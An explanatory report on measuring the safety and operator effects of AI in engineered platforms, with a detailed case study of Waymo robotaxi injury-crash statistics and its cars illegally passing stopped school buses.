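# Measuring the success of AI in complex engineered platforms: metrics for safety and for operators

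## What counts as success, and the kinds of metric

Artificial intelligence (AI) now steers cars, advises pilots when another aircraft comes too close, predicts which aircraft parts will fail and moves goods around warehouses where people also work. In each case it is one component of a platform, meaning a large engineered system of hardware, software and people, such as a vehicle fleet, an aircraft or an automated warehouse. A platform's operators are the people who drive, supervise, maintain or work beside it, on board or from a distance.

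Companies, regulators and workers often disagree about whether an AI deployment has succeeded because they measure different things. For the same fleet in the same year, a company may count deliveries per hour, a regulator may count crashes and a trade union may count injured drivers, and all three can be right. A platform can also improve its output, its availability (the share of time it is ready for use) or even its average crash rate while nobody notices a hazard or a harm to its operators.

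### AI as one part of a platform

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a typical autonomous machine as having sensors, software that decides and controls, communications, and actuators, the parts that move something. AI may perform only one of these functions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a self-driving car in more detail. The car repeatedly senses its surroundings, locates itself, recognises objects, predicts their motion, plans a path, and operates the wheels and brakes. A checker, which is separate software running alongside this main channel, can approve a proposed manoeuvre, reject it, or hand control to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state.

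A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct on a set of test cases. It is a poor measure of safety, partly because it gives every error the same weight. Salako and Muhammad work through an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a checker, which gets 49,996 right, intervenes twice when nothing is wrong, and twice lets a dangerous manoeuvre through. Its accuracy is 99.992%, and would be the same if all four errors were dangerous manoeuvres let through, or if none were. An unneeded intervention is a false alarm, an alert for a fault or danger that is not there, and it may only jolt the passengers, whereas a missed danger may kill someone. Accuracy this high can still mean frequent misses. If the checker made ten decisions a second, it would make 50,000 in under an hour and a half, and so would miss a danger more than once per hour of driving. Salako and Muhammad also show that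 an assessor who knows how many failures occurred, but not of which kind, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

Accuracy also depends on the test cases. Learned models do worse in rare situations, where much of the danger lies. The models also pick up accidental cues. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. After deployment, a model's error rate rises above its test error rate as it encounters situations that its training data covered thinly, that a simulator rendered badly, or that were once rare and have become common.

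The harm an error causes also depends on how the rest of the platform responds. If a vehicle slows down and looks again from closer when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, a weak vision model does little damage. Even an excellent model does little good if the brakes respond late or the person supervising it has stopped watching. Engineers sometimes restrict a model to conditions it can handle, such as motorways by day in good weather, but the detector that is supposed to recognise fog may itself be a learned model that makes errors. The National Academies hold that perception built on machine learning will never be perfect and that designers have to allow for this. Judging safety therefore requires measuring the whole platform in operation.

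### Three families of metric

Take an imaginary open-pit mine where driverless trucks haul ore and a controller in a distant room watches over twelve of them.

An operational metric measures output, speed, cost or availability. For the mine, it could be tonnes hauled per hour. A safety metric measures harm, or a condition known to lead to harm, such as the number of times per 1,000 truck-hours that a moving truck comes within 20 metres of a person on foot. An operator outcome is the system's effect on its operators' injuries, workload, attention, reliance on the AI, or remaining skill at working without it. At the mine, one example would be the controller's workload during a shift.

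The families of metrics overlap. If a truck strikes a mechanic, the injury counts in both the safety metrics and the operator outcomes. The families are still worth tracking separately because one can change without the others. Suppose the mine gives each controller twenty-four trucks instead of twelve. Tonnes per employee rise immediately, and close encounters with people on foot may stay flat for months, but the controller has twice as much to watch from the first day. If nobody measures workload, the change will look like a pure gain until two trucks need help at the same time.

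Operational figures are also easier to collect than figures on safety or workload, which has little to do with their importance. Every load a truck tips produces a data point, and the company's income depends on those loads. Serious injuries are rare, so they produce little data, and workload produces none unless somebody asks about it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety metrics differ in when they become available. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries or crashes. A leading indicator measures a condition that tends to precede harm, such as near misses or broken rules. A crash count is clearly a measure of safety, but it comes late, and on a quiet road it may take years to record enough crashes to support a conclusion. Near misses accumulate quickly, but someone has to show that they are correlated with the harm.

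Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, ran a test of this sort on hard braking. Most of the team work at Google, and they used speed data from cars running Google's Android Auto, which puts a phone's navigation on the dashboard. For each road segment, they counted how often a car slowed more sharply than a set threshold, and compared the counts with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. They found hard braking on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the team allowed for road type, ramps, lanes and bends. A spot near San Francisco, where traffic joining from one freeway has to cross traffic leaving for it within about 100 metres, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for Californian freeways.

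So hard braking is informative about crashes, though how informative is less settled. The coefficient linking crashes to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If that is the natural logarithm, a doubling of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and little more than 1% more in California. A manager who applied the Virginia figure in California would greatly overestimate the safety benefit of a fall in hard braking. The braking data also came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the link can only reflect things that stay fairly constant, such as road layout.

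Hard braking has a further limitation as a safety metric for AI. Li and colleagues cite two conditions from earlier research on near-crashes: the stand-in event should have a similar cause to the crash, and the two should rise and fall together. Their own study addresses the second condition for places, with mostly human drivers, so it does not show that a self-driving car that brakes hard less often is safer. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake at all, so the failure does not appear in its hard-braking record.

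Leading and lagging indicators can both serve as ordinary performance indicators, numbers that a manager would like to see rise or fall. A safety performance indicator (SPI) has a stricter definition. The term comes from UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. An SPI is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim may be false.

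*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a small worked example of a system that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks. In testing, the system found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%), which supports a claim in the safety case that the detector performs well enough. During simulated driving, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the detector has missed in each video frame and records a violation whenever that share exceeds a threshold. Confidence in the claim grows slowly while there are no violations and drops at once when one occurs, a deliberate departure from standard statistical updating. A fall in average detection from 96% to 94% would be slightly disappointing on an ordinary indicator, but on an SPI it means somebody has to ask whether the car should still be driving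 through roadworks.

This is easier in a simulator, which has a list of every cone, than on a real road, where the monitor needs another way to identify what the detector missed. An SPI can be lagging (accidents, system failures, interventions by a human driver) or leading (the number of objects the model classifies with low confidence). Working out which claims need an SPI is a task in itself, and it starts from the safety case.

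### Measuring what happens to operators

Operator outcomes are harder to measure than tonnes or crashes because most of them aren't recorded in the machine's logs. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has produced a fairly standard set of methods for measuring them, each with a well-understood weakness.

Workload is the effort a task demands compared with what a person can give. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, the operator rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, the operator then picks the scale that mattered more from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times the operator picks a scale becomes its weight, and the score is the weighted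 average. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings. Either way, the operator rates the whole task from memory, so a controller who was bored for an hour but overwhelmed for the ninety seconds that mattered may well give a middling answer.

A secondary task comes closer to measuring workload as it happens. The operator does the normal job and also presses a button, for example, whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed presses indicate that the main job leaves little spare capacity. But the extra task is itself work and can change how people do the main job, which is a good reason to keep it out of a live control room. A low workload score doesn't count as a problem in either method, although an operator with too little to do may stop paying attention.

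Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. To measure it, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as where truck seven is, which truck is nearest to a person and which will reach the junction first. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. A considerable advantage of this method is that the score does not depend on how aware people think they are. But it tests memory, and a good operator may not bother to memorise something they can see at a glance on the display. Expecting questions may also change how people watch the scene.

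Reliance is how often operators follow the AI's advice, and researchers have to count it separately for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are correct. An operator who accepts all of them makes 950 correct decisions. So does an operator who accepts 920 of the correct recommendations and rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The first operator catches none of the AI's errors, while the second catches 60% of them but also overrules the AI 30 times when it is right. If the AI gets worse, the two operators will no longer be equally accurate.

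The main weakness of reliance rates is that calculating them requires knowing which advice was correct. Researchers know this in an experiment because they planted the errors, but it can be very hard to determine when the system is in service. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Agreement with the advice is also not quite the same as reliance, because the operator might have reached the same answer alone. Careful studies therefore ask for the operator's own judgement before revealing the advice.

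In principle, a person's skill without the AI is simple to test by taking the AI away and measuring how well they do the job. The result should be compared with the same person's performance before the AI arrived, or with that of similar people who never used it. The first comparison is better, but it is impossible if the organisation measured nothing before installation. Removing the AI during live work may put other people at risk, so the tests usually happen in simulators or on recorded cases. One bad result may reflect the surprise of working without help more than a lasting loss of skill.

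Injury counts depend on people reporting that they are hurt, even though injury looks like the most solid of the operator outcomes. A bonus for injury-free months gives people a reason not to report injuries. Strain from repeated movements builds up slowly, so the count can lag behind a change in the pace of work by months, and some of those affected will have left by then.

### Rates, exposure and rare events

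A count of crashes or injuries means little unless it is divided by exposure, which is the number of miles, flight hours, hours worked or encounters with a given hazard during which the harm could have happened. Official US injury statistics, for example, report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The rate then needs a benchmark for comparison, usually the rate for people doing the same work.

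Exposure matters most when the event count is zero. In Li and colleagues' hard-braking data, road segments with no hard braking had a slightly higher crash rate than those with the lowest measurable amount. Most of the segments with none had too little traffic for a hard-braking event to show up in the period, so their zero counts reflected low traffic more than low danger.

There is a simple way to work out how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that events occur independently, at a constant true rate λ per unit of exposure. The chance of seeing none in n units is then e^(−λn). Now look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a record this clean:

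e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996

λ ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients. At exactly 30, the rule gives 10%, close to the 9.5% from the full calculation for independent trials. The rule applies equally to tests of operators. Someone who catches all 30 errors planted in an AI's advice might still, on that evidence, miss as many as one in ten.

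A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the US average. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles.

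The benchmark is a little uncertain. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, dated 10 November 2026, gives a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 294 million miles. But the rate was 1.05 for the first half of 2025 and 1.10 for the full year, so a half-year figure may understate the full-year rate. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a non-profit, gives 1.12 for the same six months of 2026, which would mean about 268 million miles. Land Line's *Driving was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025* (2026) explains that the Council takes its death counts from national health statistics and includes private roads as well as public ones. The full-year 2025 estimate of 1.10 seems the most sensible choice for now.

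A harder problem is that an acceptable fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as the average can expect three deaths in 273 million miles and has a 5% chance of having none. A fleet with half the average death rate would pass about 22% of the time, and even one with a tenth of the average rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 430 million miles. These calculations assume that the software stays the same and that the miles resemble the national mix of roads, weather and vehicles. In practice, developers keep changing the software, and no commercial fleet's miles resemble that mix.

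In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distance. An engineering.com article on their work, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives their figure as 275 million failure-free miles at a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Fleets have grown a great deal since, but robotaxi analysts still rely on injury crashes and other more frequent events, because there are enough of these to analyze long before there are enough deaths.

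### How a good number can coexist with a hazard

A platform can have good operational figures and a serious hazard at the same time for at least five reasons. Severe events may be so rare that the platform runs normally for years without one. An average may combine different conditions, so that many quiet motorway miles outweigh a bad record at junctions. Analysts may have chosen the wrong denominator, dividing by miles when the danger arises only during encounters, such as those with pedestrians. The AI may have shifted the harm to people the metric leaves out, such as other road users or workers at the next station on the line. Or the machine may be breaking a rule every day, creating a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

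## Waymo robotaxis: injury rates and school-bus violations

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. According to the company's figures, they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. They have also repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit no one, so these violations do not appear in the crash figures.

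### Miles per disengagement

Before driverless cars had enough miles for crash statistics, outsiders often compared companies by miles per disengagement. A disengagement happens when a car leaves autonomous mode, typically because the test driver takes over. California required companies to report their disengagements, so anyone could divide the miles by the number of disengagements and rank the companies.

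The disengagement count was a poor guide to safety because it depended heavily on the test drivers. Companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules. Suppose two companies run identical software, but one tells its test drivers to take over whenever a cyclist wobbles and the other tells them to wait and see. The second company will report more miles per disengagement, and will have taken more risks to do so. Testing on quiet roads also improves the figure. Nobody can tell from the count what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

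Miles per event is an awkward unit. On its safety data page, Waymo repeats an example from a checklist of good practice for such studies. One system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Waymo uses crashes per million miles, which makes that difference visible.

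California adopted its new rules in April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports, which the DMV said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only when the test driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Commenters had requested the change, complaining that they had to report routine events. The narrower count should contain less noise, but someone must now judge whether each takeover followed a real failure.

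California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the rules also require data on miles travelled, hard braking and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck, as well as fuller collision reports. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. According to Inside Global Tech, this power took effect on 1 July 2026, and companies must respond within 72 hours. The notices may be the most useful of these additions for tracking school-bus violations, because a car can pass a stopped bus without braking hard, getting stuck, hitting anything or malfunctioning.

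### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The comparison needs only the number of crashes and miles driven for Waymo and for human drivers. Most of the work is in counting them the same way for both.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires under a rule called the Standing General Order. Companies must report every crash in which an airbag goes off or anyone alleges an injury. Until June 2025 they also had to report any property damage. Since then, they have had to report many minor crashes only if the damage exceeds $1,000, but must still report others below that amount, such as those in which the robotaxi strikes another vehicle. No set of human crash data follows the same reporting rules, so Waymo (2025) announced in its release notes that it would stop comparing property-damage crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an analysis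 of the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had already urged caution about that comparison because people leave so many small crashes unreported.

The data on human drivers' crashes come from state police records, which follow different conventions, and Waymo adjusts its own count to match. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. This makes the counts consistent, but it also excludes a crash between two other cars caused by a robotaxi stopping suddenly, if neither car touches the robotaxi.

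Waymo then sorts the crashes by outcome. "Any injury reported" covers injuries from minor to fatal, to anyone inside or outside the Waymo. A second category covers crashes in which an airbag goes off in any vehicle, and a third covers those in which one goes off in the Waymo. Waymo counts a crash as "serious injury or worse" if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. If Waymo has requested the report but not received it by publication, it marks the case as unknown, so the newest figures could rise slightly later.

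Police statistics often give the number of crashes, but a company's record gives the number of its vehicles that crashed. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is. Waymo avoids this by using crashed vehicles on both sides of its comparison.

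The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them, so the results apply only to surface streets.

Even within a county, some streets are much more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small map cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

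NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to compensate. It does not adjust the serious-injury or airbag benchmarks, for which it has no suitable estimate of underreporting.

Finally, Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved the result. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. If crashes occur independently, a fleet with a true average of 8.8 over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet with a true average of 0.6 would have three or more equally rarely. Comparing these averages with the expected 58 gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This treats the human rate as exactly known, which adds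 little error because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. But the interval accounts only for chance, so if the benchmark is too high, the whole interval is too favourable to Waymo.

### The results to June 2026

Waymo's cars had 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the human benchmark. Their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the benchmark's 3.77. Their rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle was also 82% lower.

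The injury reduction has changed little since the early data. Kusano and colleagues found an 85% reduction over 7.1 million miles, when Waymo's rate was 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, lower than today's. The rise since then is weak evidence that the cars have got worse, because the early rate is based on only three crashes and Waymo later began counting injuries of unknown severity.

The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury:

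| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

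Front-to-rear crashes make up roughly a sixth of the expected total but nearly half of Waymo's own. One likely reason is that even a very good driver can do little about the car behind. But these totals include both crashes in which a Waymo ran into another vehicle and crashes in which another vehicle ran into it, and Waymo doesn't assign fault. If robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the people following them, they may be partly responsible for some of the 88 crashes.

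The reduction in injury crashes depends as much on the human benchmark as on Waymo's own rate. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark and would be about 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo therefore adjusts its benchmark for location and advises against using a national average.

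The correction for unreported crashes is easier to test. If people report only 68% of injury crashes, removing the correction means multiplying the benchmark by 0.68:

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56

1 − 0.67/2.56 ≈ 0.74

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. In Los Angeles, where the gap is narrowest, it falls from 65% to about 49%. Removing the correction is a harsh test because people do leave crashes unreported. But reporting may differ between cities, so the national figure of 32% could be wrong for any one of them. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any correction, so the main finding doesn't depend on this assumption.

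### Objections to the comparison

One concern is that Waymo evaluates its own safety record. Waymo responds that it uses crash reports it is legally required to file, publishes the data for anyone to download, and has had its methods peer reviewed. Others can therefore check its calculations, although the peer-reviewed papers behind the method are largely by its own staff. KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a National Public Radio report, mentions independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

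Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo cites a study led by Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, which found 76% fewer property-damage claims over 3.8 million miles and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, so the studies aren't independent even though the claims are a separate source of data.

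Critics can also object that "human drivers" is too easy a standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars with poor brakes. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would do better, and so might a professional taxi driver. Waymo says that it is comparing its cars only with the driving that happens now, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate crash rates for sober drivers or for taxis. The Swiss Re research partly accounts for vehicle age, but not for sobriety or attention. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

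A robotaxi is also empty some of the time, so it has fewer people inside to injure. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car has passengers. The reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are almost the same, which suggests that empty seats explain little of the reduction in injuries.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on deaths. Waymo doesn't compare fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in the places where it operates. It counts them in "serious injury or worse", so the three crashes in that category could include deaths. By the rule of three, 271.3 million miles is almost enough to show that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the national rate, but only if the fleet has had no deaths, and the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo also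 cites a simulation that put its software in place of human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company simulation of crashes that human drivers caused, and the software may fail in ways that people don't.

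Waymo also pools all its driverless miles, regardless of software version. It argues, correctly, that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to analyze. But pooling can make a fault introduced by a recent update hard to detect, because the record includes years of good driving by earlier versions.

These objections mainly cast doubt on the exact percentages. On surface streets in these cities, Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. It is much less clear how they compare with a careful person in a modern car, or how often they have fatal crashes.

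### Passing stopped school buses

When a US school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers generally must stop and wait until the bus retracts the arm, although some states exempt oncoming traffic on wide or divided roads. Children may cross in front of the bus, where drivers often can't see them.

Waymo began rolling out a new software release in August 2025, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to the company's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

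On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA wrote in its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that earlier incidents were likely, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

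The largest body of evidence came from Austin, where the school district has cameras on its buses. By 20 November the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

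Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing stopped school buses at a higher rate than before, and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the next scheduled update, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December to register the software repair it had already made. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers".

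The violations continued, and the Austin district reported its 20th on 1 December. By late January Waymo had received at least four more since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them.

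The explanation in the recall report may also be incomplete. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blames. If any of the nine happened in the spring, the cars had a problem with school buses before the release.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

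The repair may have reduced weekly violations even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. About nine school weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and roughly 35 between the repair and the recall query, so a fix that eliminated two-thirds of violations per week would still leave more of them after the repair than before it. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the total number of incidents isn't public. Even so, a recall remedy is supposed to remove the defect, and Waymo's cars still passed stopped buses after this one.

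### Why the crash rates did not show it

None of these violations caused a collision, so the crash rate would have been the same if every Waymo had stopped correctly for every school bus.

A collision would barely have changed the injury record either. If a Waymo had hit and seriously injured a child getting off a bus, pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from seven to eight, against 93 expected, and the reduction would have fallen from about 92% to 91%. Serious-injury crashes would have risen from three to four, and that reduction would have fallen from about 95% to 93%.

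Waymo's engineers were tracking how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and an increase led them to the fault. This measure was a leading indicator, as described in the previous section, but the process was slow. The first known event was on 22 September, and the last car received the fix eight weeks later. The cars kept driving during school hours throughout those weeks.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, sees this as a failure of the decision process. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks what should make a company stop operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. He says Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses, and as far as he knows it did neither. He also argues that if the fault came with new software, the millions of miles driven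 by older versions did not show that the new version was safe around school buses.

A reader replied to Koopman that a few rare failures may be acceptable if robotaxis prevent many injuries overall. That argument would be strong if the only choice were between today's robotaxis and none, since the comparison implies about 840 fewer injury crashes. But Austin asked for a pause of only about eight hours on school days, in one city. The pause would have given up some of the safety benefit during those hours. To argue against it, Waymo would need to show that this benefit was larger than the risk to children at bus stops, which crash rates alone can't show.

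### Violations per school-bus encounter

In January 2026 Waymo said it was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". It added that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. School-transport officials estimate from surveys that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year nationwide.

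People often pass stopped school buses, but the 10,000 violations by all of Austin's drivers can't be compared with the 20 by Waymo's small fleet without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. Testing Waymo's claim would require the number of violations per encounter for Waymo cars and for human drivers on the same roads.

Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo might be ten times worse than human drivers. He doesn't show his calculation, but a similar one is possible for Austin. Waymo's twenty violations between August and the start of December are a pace of nearly 50 per school year, or about 0.5% of the human total. Waymo would therefore match human drivers if its cars made up about 0.5% of the city's traffic. Austin accounts for 8% of Waymo's two million weekly miles, or roughly 155,000. A million residents driving the national average would cover about 185 million miles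 a week. Waymo's share of traffic would then be under 0.1%, and its violation rate five or six times the human one.

The same calculation for the first two months after the fix, with four violations, gives a little over twice the human rate. Either estimate could be off by a factor of several. Much of the human mileage is on freeways, where school buses don't stop, and nobody outside Waymo knows how much its cars drive at school times. The district has also since revised the human count down from 10,000. Still, these estimates suggest that Waymo's claim was far from obvious in January and needed evidence.

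In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the missing denominator for a violation rate. Waymo is well placed to answer because its cars record their surroundings. The same count for human drivers is harder to get, since bus cameras catch the drivers who pass and somebody would have to review the footage to count those who stopped. An encounter should mean a bus with its stop arm out and a car that the law requires to stop. Including every moving bus that a Waymo follows would make the violation rate misleadingly low.

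With both numbers, the question would not take long to answer. Suppose human drivers pass illegally once in every 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, a fleet could show it was at least as good by completing 3,000 encounters without a violation. If Waymo's cars do meet thousands of stopped buses a week, they would reach that total within weeks during term, whereas comparing death rates takes years of driving.

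The absence of citations since March is weaker evidence, because part of that period was the summer holiday and a violation is cited only if someone catches and reports it. Austin's buses have cameras, but Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. The Los Angeles school district said it had no documented incidents, which may mean that the cars committed no violations there or that nobody was recording. Eight months without a citation in Austin would still be good news, particularly if Waymo could report how many buses its cars had stopped for.

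Waymo and human drivers differ in how their behaviour changes after a violation, which even a rate per encounter does not show. Koopman says that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. A ticket changes the behaviour of the driver who gets it, but a fault in Waymo's software remains in every car that runs it until the company finds and repairs it.

### Remote assistants and their errors

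At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

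This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and doesn't yet give a cause. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars with human drivers. The Waymo's failure differed from the one in the recall report, when the software moved the car without human input in the autumn. This time the car stopped and sent a request for help, and a person gave it the wrong answer.

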